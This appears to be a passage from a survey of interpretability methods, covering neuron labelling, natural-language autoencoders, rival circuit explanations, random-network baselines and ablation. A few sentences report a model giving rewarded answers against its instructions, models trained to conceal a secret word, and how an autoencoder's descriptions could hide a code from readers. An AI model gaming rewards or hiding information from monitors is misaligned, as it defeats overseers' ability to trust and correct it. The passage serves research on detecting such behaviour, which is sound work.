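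OpenAI's scores used five top passages and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculated how easily a wrong label can pass this test. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5 percent, so the label would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of its two years.

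Reporting scores separately for different kinds of passages can make the problem visible. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported separate scores for top passages, random passages and a mixture of the two.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and said that the "vast majority" scored poorly even on this generous test. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, with scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's labels improved when the model was prompted to generate counterexamples and revise its labels.

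### A stricter audit

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of those 1,700 high-scoring neurons. They looked for false positives by using GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and to write a sentence containing each one. They looked for false negatives by searching a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron, then using GPT-3.5 to check whether those words fitted the label.

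The neurons were active on only 64 percent of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50 percent of the examples that activated the neurons. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The labels did contain some information. They scored 0.56 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

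Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have more accurate labels (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, choosing the highest-scoring labels from this group would not have yielded more accurate ones.

The audit also tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their labels. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but gives a neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on that neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues made such swaps in groups of neurons on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring their response to the relevant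 words had a much larger effect, so choosing by label missed useful neurons in the model.

This part of the audit tests a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI had said that its labels describe only when a neuron is active, not its effects on the rest of the model. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the model uses the neuron labeled "years" to process information about years, though a reader who sees the label will probably assume it does.

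Huang and colleagues also criticise the labels as vague. More than 30 percent of them contain the phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, so the label would seem to fit whether or not the neuron responded to pasta.

### How researchers score labels now

Simulation is slow because a model has to predict the unit's activation on every token. EleutherAI introduced two cheaper tests in 2024. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the unit according to its label. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones that should activate the unit. Both tests use passages from across the unit's activation range, not just the top. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300,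 compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, was still offering fuzzing scores in 2026.

Like simulation, these tests have the weakness of comparing active passages with random inactive ones, which rarely contain near misses such as "bus stop". EleutherAI also found that the judging model was very bad at noticing when fuzzing had highlighted the wrong words. In a harder test, a model was given only a feature's label and had to write new sentences that would activate the feature. For a significant share of the labels, the sentences did not activate it, though some of these failures may have come from the model's writing rather than the label.

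Some features can be understood only through their effects. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation but raised the logits of "she" and "her". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore adds intervention scoring, which changes a feature and checks whether people or models can interpret the effect on the output.

Researchers still judge a feature's description mainly by how well it predicts when the feature is active, or by how changing the feature alters the output, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Shi, Li and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even when its description is accurate. A good score also means little if the same method does nearly as well on a random network.

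Tests that use human judges also need careful design. In a common test for image models, people see pictures that strongly activate a feature and pictures that barely activate it, then choose which of two new pictures will activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information. People should have been right 50 percent of the time, but they were right 60 percent of the time for one model and 53.6 percent for another. They could often rule out the wrong picture without knowing what the feature was.

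Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active, and to describe the feature in their own words. Across the six models compared, people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were.

### Natural-language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes a model's whole activation at one layer and token instead of labelling units one at a time. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns the activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

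Both copies start by learning from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Further training then rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The double bars stand for the distance between two activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

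The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. But the descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. The researchers recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them with other methods.

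*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment on the Alignment Forum, found that an NLA's explanations can be much less accurate with little loss in reconstruction. It compared an NLA trained in the normal way with one that started from deliberately false summaries. The normal one reached an FVE of 0.70, and a language model judged 7.6 percent of its claims plausible. The other reached 0.68, with only 0.7 percent of its claims judged plausible.

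One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes those words, still reached an FVE of 0.67. A small amount of correct information may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64 percent of its claims about themes were plausible, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

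### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem comes from the test itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description doesn't explain what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If so, the score would stay the same if the second part were deleted or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

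If the second part affects the reconstruction, it is rewarded only for bringing the result closer to the original activation, which a false claim can do as well as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence of this when they deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims on a related topic worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim matches the topic, not whether it is true. The trends were noisy, and the experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

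The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. When this difference was added at high enough strength, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

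Šekrst and Geld accept these results but say they show only that the words point to a state that affects the output. That state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give even numbers, and the edit would work in each case. This is a fair objection to calling the state a "belief", but the edits tested predictions that could have failed, so they are much better evidence than the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose using such edits to check individual claims, and marking each claim as a hypothesis until it passes. Their disagreement with the Anthropic researchers is therefore mostly about how to present the descriptions. The problem is hardest for descriptions of hidden motives, which there may be no independent way to check.

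*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that the descriptions carry information. The researchers trained models to conceal a secret word, then used an NLA to describe how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word. This result shows that the descriptions can identify what an activation contains, but it does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection about what the activation does.

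Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "French" for "Russian" and "Russian" for "French", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The score would be the same, but every reader would be misled. The proof shows only that this could happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) guards against such codes by using a second reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser, and it judges each claim separately.

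Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from NLA descriptions of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The readers were automated systems, including a language model acting as a judge. They had to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones, and were scored on a scale from 0 percent for uninformed guessing to 100 percent for perfect ranking. For Qwen, readers scored 58 to 74 percent when the false accounts came from other conversations. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the language-model judge scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same judge scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself.

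A final test examined the models' own reasoning, which cannot be determined from a transcript. Denamganaï asked the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then asked the same questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

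## Rival explanations and random networks

Several explanations of one network can contradict each other and still pass the same test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. Suppose a receipt shows only that a book and a pen cost £10 together. The price of the pen is not identifiable, because the book could cost £8 and the pen £2, or the book £7 and the pen £3. Formally, a statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values θ and θ′ always lead to different distributions of data (P_θ ≠ P_θ′).

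*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity for a given behaviour. Rival explanations cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as in the IOI paper, and so assume that there is only one.

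### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

GPT-2 small has too many possible explanations to list, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to try a very large share of the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They then looked for explanations in the two ways common in interpretability research.

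One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. For each possible subnetwork, a program deleted the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. It found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that did so without error. The researchers then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that each neuron in these circuits might be computing. Activations are decimal numbers, so treating a neuron as a gate means choosing a cut-off and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if its gates fitted the activations on all the test data. The average circuit had 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

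The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers tried two. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then checks that both hold. The other computes "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", then checks whether either holds. Each step has to correspond to some group of neurons. To test a proposed match, the researchers copied a group's activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output was what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it was. The researchers found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that scored 100 percent, including some for each algorithm.

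This tiny network therefore had 45,702 explanations that passed, most of them incompatible with one another by the researchers' definition. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons.

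Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks, so explanations of it may be more constrained than those of a network that does only XOR. Méloux and colleagues did not test a language model, but they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

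### Working one gate by hand

The researchers list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, one first-layer neuron, P, computes "not both" (1 unless both inputs are 1) and another, Q, computes "neither" (1 only if both inputs are 0). In the other half, P and Q swap functions. The activations below are invented but fit the published cut-offs.

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | P is "not both", Q is "neither" | P is "neither", Q is "not both" | XOR |
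|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.92 | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.46 | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.17 | 0.00 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 0 | 0 |

The first interpretation uses cut-offs of −0.003 for P and 0.693 for Q, and the second uses 0.321 and 0.230. In both, XOR is 1 exactly when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0, so both fit all the data. Each neuron becomes less active as more of the inputs are 1, so it can represent either "not both" or "neither", depending on the cut-off. "Both neurons count the 1s" might be a more accurate explanation, but the search could not have found it because it allowed only logic gates.

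Swapping an activation would distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0, 1 but gives P its activation from 1, 1, which is −0.17. If P computes "not both", the swap changes its logical value from 1 to 0, and the output should become 0. If P computes "neither", its logical value was already 0, so the output should still be 1.

The search that started from circuits made no such swaps, which helps explain why it accepted 114,230 interpretations of this network. The search that started from algorithms, which did use swaps, tried 56 formulas for XOR and accepted four, with 12 ways of matching them to neurons. The comparison is rough because the two searches covered different candidates, but it suggests that using swaps rules out far more interpretations than requiring a good fit to ordinary runs does.

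The explanations also disagree less than the large counts suggest. Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in how the last neuron would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs. The four accepted formulas reduce to two if we ignore whether 0 or 1 stands for "true" at each step, and one of those two is the other with a redundant check added. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which neuron does what. In the main example, though, the two algorithms had different steps and both passed perfectly.

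In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This argument works well when the rival explanations agree on everything people will use them for. It works less well for P and Q, because someone who wanted to disable the "neither" step would need to know which neuron to change.

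Similar problems arise outside toy networks, and researchers have published two different accounts of one network that does group arithmetic, such as combining rearrangements of objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one experimental effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, and that sparse autoencoders do not give a unique set of features. It also describes work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. Researchers may therefore be able to agree on an algorithm even when its exact location is uncertain.

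### Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR searches assigned each step of an algorithm to its own neurons. In larger networks, information about a step is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a mapping, a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers φ(h). They assign some of these numbers to a step of the algorithm, replace them with the values from another input, apply φ in reverse to get new activations, and run the rest of the network on those. Most studies restrict φ to linear functions, such as rotations.

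Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
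- In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces distinct activations, φ can act as a lookup table that maps those activations to the values the algorithm would have at each step. After a swap, the inverse of φ can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but the algorithm's steps are in φ and need not correspond to anything the network does. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

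*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this work as a proof about random networks, but the last assumption excludes nearly all of them because they don't solve the task. The evidence on untrained networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used a simple algorithm for IOI, in which one intermediate step records whether the names come in the order ABBA (as in "Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana") or ABAB. They looked for this step in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A powerful non-linear φ reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

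Linear mappings gave more informative results. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The score of a linear φ roughly followed the model's performance, whereas a non-linear φ with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before the model's training began. The non-linear φ was a neural network trained to produce the right answers, so some of the ability to do the task was probably in φ. The non-linear φ also did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

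The theorem covers any algorithm, but a trainable φ may not find every match. In a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, one of the three algorithms never scored much above 50 percent with any kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect their φ was too small for it.

### Restricting the mapping

Philosophers met a similar problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between the states of an object and the states of a program is allowed, the claim that the object runs the program is trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the new theorem and connect it to this argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Geiger helped develop the mapping method that Sutter and colleagues tested.

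Geiger and colleagues reply that a network may implement an algorithm in this weak sense without the algorithm explaining much. Even a very strange mapping would be enough to control one network on one fixed set of inputs, but people usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child has learned a general rule for comparing pairs, the child should also succeed with arrows. A lookup table for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They therefore want mappings that use the network's own way of storing information, so that new inputs will fit into the same steps.

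Linear mappings are a reasonable first choice because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers know of no step in a trained large language model that is stored non-linearly, but they have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. The right restriction may therefore differ between kinds of network. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear mappings after seeing their results, but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

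Restricting the mappings prevents a researcher from matching every algorithm to every network, but it doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will match. In the XOR networks, rival explanations passed even though the mappings were cut-offs on individual neurons or small groups of neurons, which are about as simple as mappings can be.

### The dead salmon

The experiments on untrained models suggest that researchers can control for this with almost any method by also running it on a case with no learned mechanism to find. The result is called a null baseline. If the method produces an equally good explanation there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism described.

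The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests.

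Researchers can easily make the same mistake with attention heads. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has anything to do with sport, and a researcher tests each one for a link between its activations and sentences about sport. At the 5 percent level, each test has a 5 percent chance of finding a link by accident, so the researcher should expect about seven hits (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9 percent. The researcher could then read sentences that activate those heads and give each head a plausible role.

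A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 144 heads would then have to pass at about the 0.035 percent level, and the chance of even one false hit would be at most 5 percent. The name mover heads in the IOI circuit have better support than the imaginary sport heads, because Wang and colleagues showed that they copy names far more often than an average head, which served as a kind of null baseline.

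### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares three authors with the XOR study, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several directions in the activations were correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

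They propose comparing a trained network with many randomised versions of it. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, scores each result and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Researchers can score a trained network and 99 random ones on a measure such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. If 3 of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/100, or 0.04. Researchers can also make the comparison in other ways, such as by shuffling the labels.

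The test was also applied to trained BERT, using 20 random networks for comparison. Probes for favourable reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160M for the locations of named places. For comparison, it randomised most of the model but kept the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, but the trained model did better than the random versions by its final layers.

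The negative result for film reviews is weaker evidence than it seems. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network fails at the 5 percent level if even one random network matches it by chance. The trained network's advantage also grew in later layers, and a test with more random networks might have detected it.

Correcting for many tests can require many more random networks. To test 144 heads separately at the 5 percent level with a Bonferroni correction, a researcher would need at least 2,879 random networks before any head could pass. The researcher could instead record the highest score among all the heads in each random network and check whether a trained head beats those maximum scores. This needs only 19 random networks, because a head that beats all 19 maximums has a p-value of 1/20, or 5 percent.

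### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have used random networks to check several popular explanation methods. One of these, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can still look plausible after the network's weights have been randomised. A method that mostly traces the edges in a picture will outline a dog whatever the weights are, and a person who sees the outline may assume that the network recognised the dog.

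Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, while one kept the trained embeddings. For a control with almost no structure, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

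A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels with EleutherAI's fuzzing test, which uses highlighted words. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer transformers and a study of models trained on chess had also found a clear difference between trained and random models.

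The features differed even where the scores were similar. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features tended to respond to only one token or a few. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate for such a feature, so it deserves a high score for predicting activations. But an average of such scores is not evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned.

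### Circuits against random circuits

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise the explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compares published circuits with random circuits from the same model. One test checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90 percent. Suppose a circuit beats 97 out of 100 random ones. If it were better than only 90 percent of all random circuits, it would do this well less than 1 percent of the time, so the researchers could conclude that the true share is above 90 percent.

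They also used a random baseline to look for unnecessary connections. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured how much performance changed. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change performance more than this. If it doesn't, the circuit probably doesn't need that connection.

This was one of three strict tests. Another was whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other about equally often, as they should if the circuit fully accounts for the model's performance. The third was whether, with the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the model was still related to that of the full model.

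| Circuit | As good as the full model | Nothing relevant left outside it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (completing notes in computer code) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |

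Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the circuits found in trained models as "far from being random subnetworks". The two conclusions are compatible because the IOI circuit can contain many of the right components while including some unnecessary connections and missing others that matter. For two of the circuits, the researchers could remove 20 percent of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

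How hard it is to beat random circuits depends on how researchers choose them. A random circuit with only a few connections will usually fail completely, so almost any reasonable proposal would beat it. Random circuits are a harder test if they are the same size as the proposed circuit or share some of its important components. Shi and colleagues therefore varied how they chose the random circuits.

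### Structure in a random network

The comparison with the salmon is misleading in one respect, because a random network does respond to its input. Any response to photographs in a dead salmon's scan is noise, but in BERT with random weights, "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and an average over the sentence keeps some trace of which words were in it. A probe can learn which traces go with favourable reviews. Some of the correlations in the film-review example may have been accidents, but a probe that works on new sentences has probably found a real correlation, which a correction for multiple tests would not remove.

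The same applies to sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many concepts that each appear rarely, and that a random network may preserve or even strengthen this structure. On this view, the interpretable features an autoencoder finds in a random network describe that network correctly. The null baseline rules out the further claim that the network acquired those features through training.

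The choice of baseline therefore depends on the claim. A fully random network can test whether training mattered at all. To test whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings, researchers have to keep the embeddings and randomise the rest, as in the experiment on place names. The size of the random weights can matter too. Heap and colleagues found that the trained model was more similar to random models with the same average and spread of weights than to its own state before training, so the untrained model would have been an easier baseline to beat.

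*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating any of these baselines "a very low bar". A random network rarely computes XOR, so all 45,702 explanations of the XOR network, including those that contradict each other, would easily beat a baseline of random networks. The paper argues that failure to correct for many tests was a simple oversight, whereas the deeper problem in interpretability is that the usual evidence doesn't identify one explanation.

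They recommend that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L. For neurons P and Q, both interpretations have zero error if the questions cover only ordinary inputs. They no longer tie if the questions include what happens on input (0, 1) when P is set to its activation from input (1, 1). More varied questions separate more rivals, but each question takes further experiments to answer. When several explanations still tie, the paper recommends that researchers report that uncertainty instead of publishing one explanation as if it were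 the only one.

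## Ablation and activation patching

Replacing activations can distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary runs equally well, as with neurons P and Q in the XOR network. In activation patching, researchers copy the replacement activation from another run of the model, whereas in ablation it need not come from a real run.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with the example of a model that can complete sentences about where famous landmarks are. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that component's activation with the stored one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps retrieve the locations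 of landmarks.

Most patches don't change the answer, so researchers usually measure a smaller effect, such as a change in logit difference.

Ablation and patching experiments differ in how much they replace. Researchers can replace a head's whole output, which affects every later component, or only the signal that one later component receives from it. They can do this at every position in the text or just one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

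### Choosing the replacement

Suppose a head outputs a single number, rather than the long list of numbers in a real activation. It outputs 6 when the right answer is the first name in a sentence and 4 when it is the second. The average, 5, is the same for every sentence, and later layers might use it as a signal that a name should come next. The difference from 5 indicates which name. Each type of ablation removes different information.

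| Replacement | Value in the example | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model needs the head's output at all |
| Mean | 5 | Whether it needs the part that varies between inputs |
| Resample | 4 or 6, from another sentence | Whether it needs the output to come from this input |
| Learned | The constant that does least harm | How well it can do with no information from the head about this input |

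Zero ablation can do damage simply because later layers never normally receive a zero from that head. Adding random noise to the model's input has a similar problem. The mean is usually closer to the head's normal output, although in this example no sentence produces a 5. Resample ablation always uses a real activation, but one from the wrong sentence can point the model to the wrong name, as when a 4 replaces a 6. For IOI, researchers avoid this by taking replacements from sentences with three unrelated names.

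In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed "optimal ablation", which uses an optimiser to find the replacement constant that leaves the model performing best. The mean is one of the possible constants, so a successful search does at least as well as mean ablation on the data it used. Any remaining loss is more likely to come from missing information than from an unsuitable replacement.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection appear essential. Earlier researchers had treated the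 zero-ablation circuit as correct when testing three circuit-finding programs that relied on resample ablation, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the resample-ablation circuit as correct and had all three programs ablate connections, each found that circuit perfectly.

A set of prompts is not enough to define the best circuit for a task, because the circuit also depends on the ablation method. For IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation would include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while one found with mean ablation would include only the parts that choose between the names.

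### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers ablate a circuit to test whether the model needs it, and ablate everything else to test whether the circuit is enough on its own. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two heads can supply the right name, each is enough, so the model can do without the other. An early head that every later step depends on may be needed but not enough on its own.

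Researchers sometimes test sufficiency in the opposite direction, by running the model on a sentence with unrelated names and restoring the circuit's activations from the original sentence. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored signal can travel through components outside the circuit, so a good result may partly depend on them. Replacing every signal outside the circuit prevents this.

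The IOI paper added two checks, completeness and minimality. F(X) is the average logit difference when the heads in X work normally and all others are ablated. M is the full set of heads, C is the circuit, and "∖" means "without".

Completeness: F(C ∖ K) ≈ F(M ∖ K) for every subset K of C

Minimality: for every head v in C, there is a subset K of the other heads in C for which F(C ∖ K) and F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) differ substantially

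Suppose the logit difference is 3 if head A or head B works, and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only A scores 3, the same as the full model, so it passes the sufficiency test. But if A is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3. The circuit is incomplete because it leaves out B.

Adding B makes the circuit complete, but removing A alone from the larger circuit now has no effect. The minimality check allows removing other heads first so that heads like A aren't mistaken for unnecessary ones. Once B is removed, removing A lowers the score from 3 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

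A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets (2²⁶), too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets found by searching for the largest mismatch between the circuit and the model. Some subsets from the search produced large mismatches, so the circuit is incomplete. Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test that simultaneously makes every swap an explanation permits.

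### The faithfulness score

Researchers often summarise a sufficiency test as a normalised score:

F = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

F stands for faithfulness in the narrow sense, and the empty circuit is the model with every component under study ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the empty circuit and 1 if it matches the full model. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the proposed circuit. Then F = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

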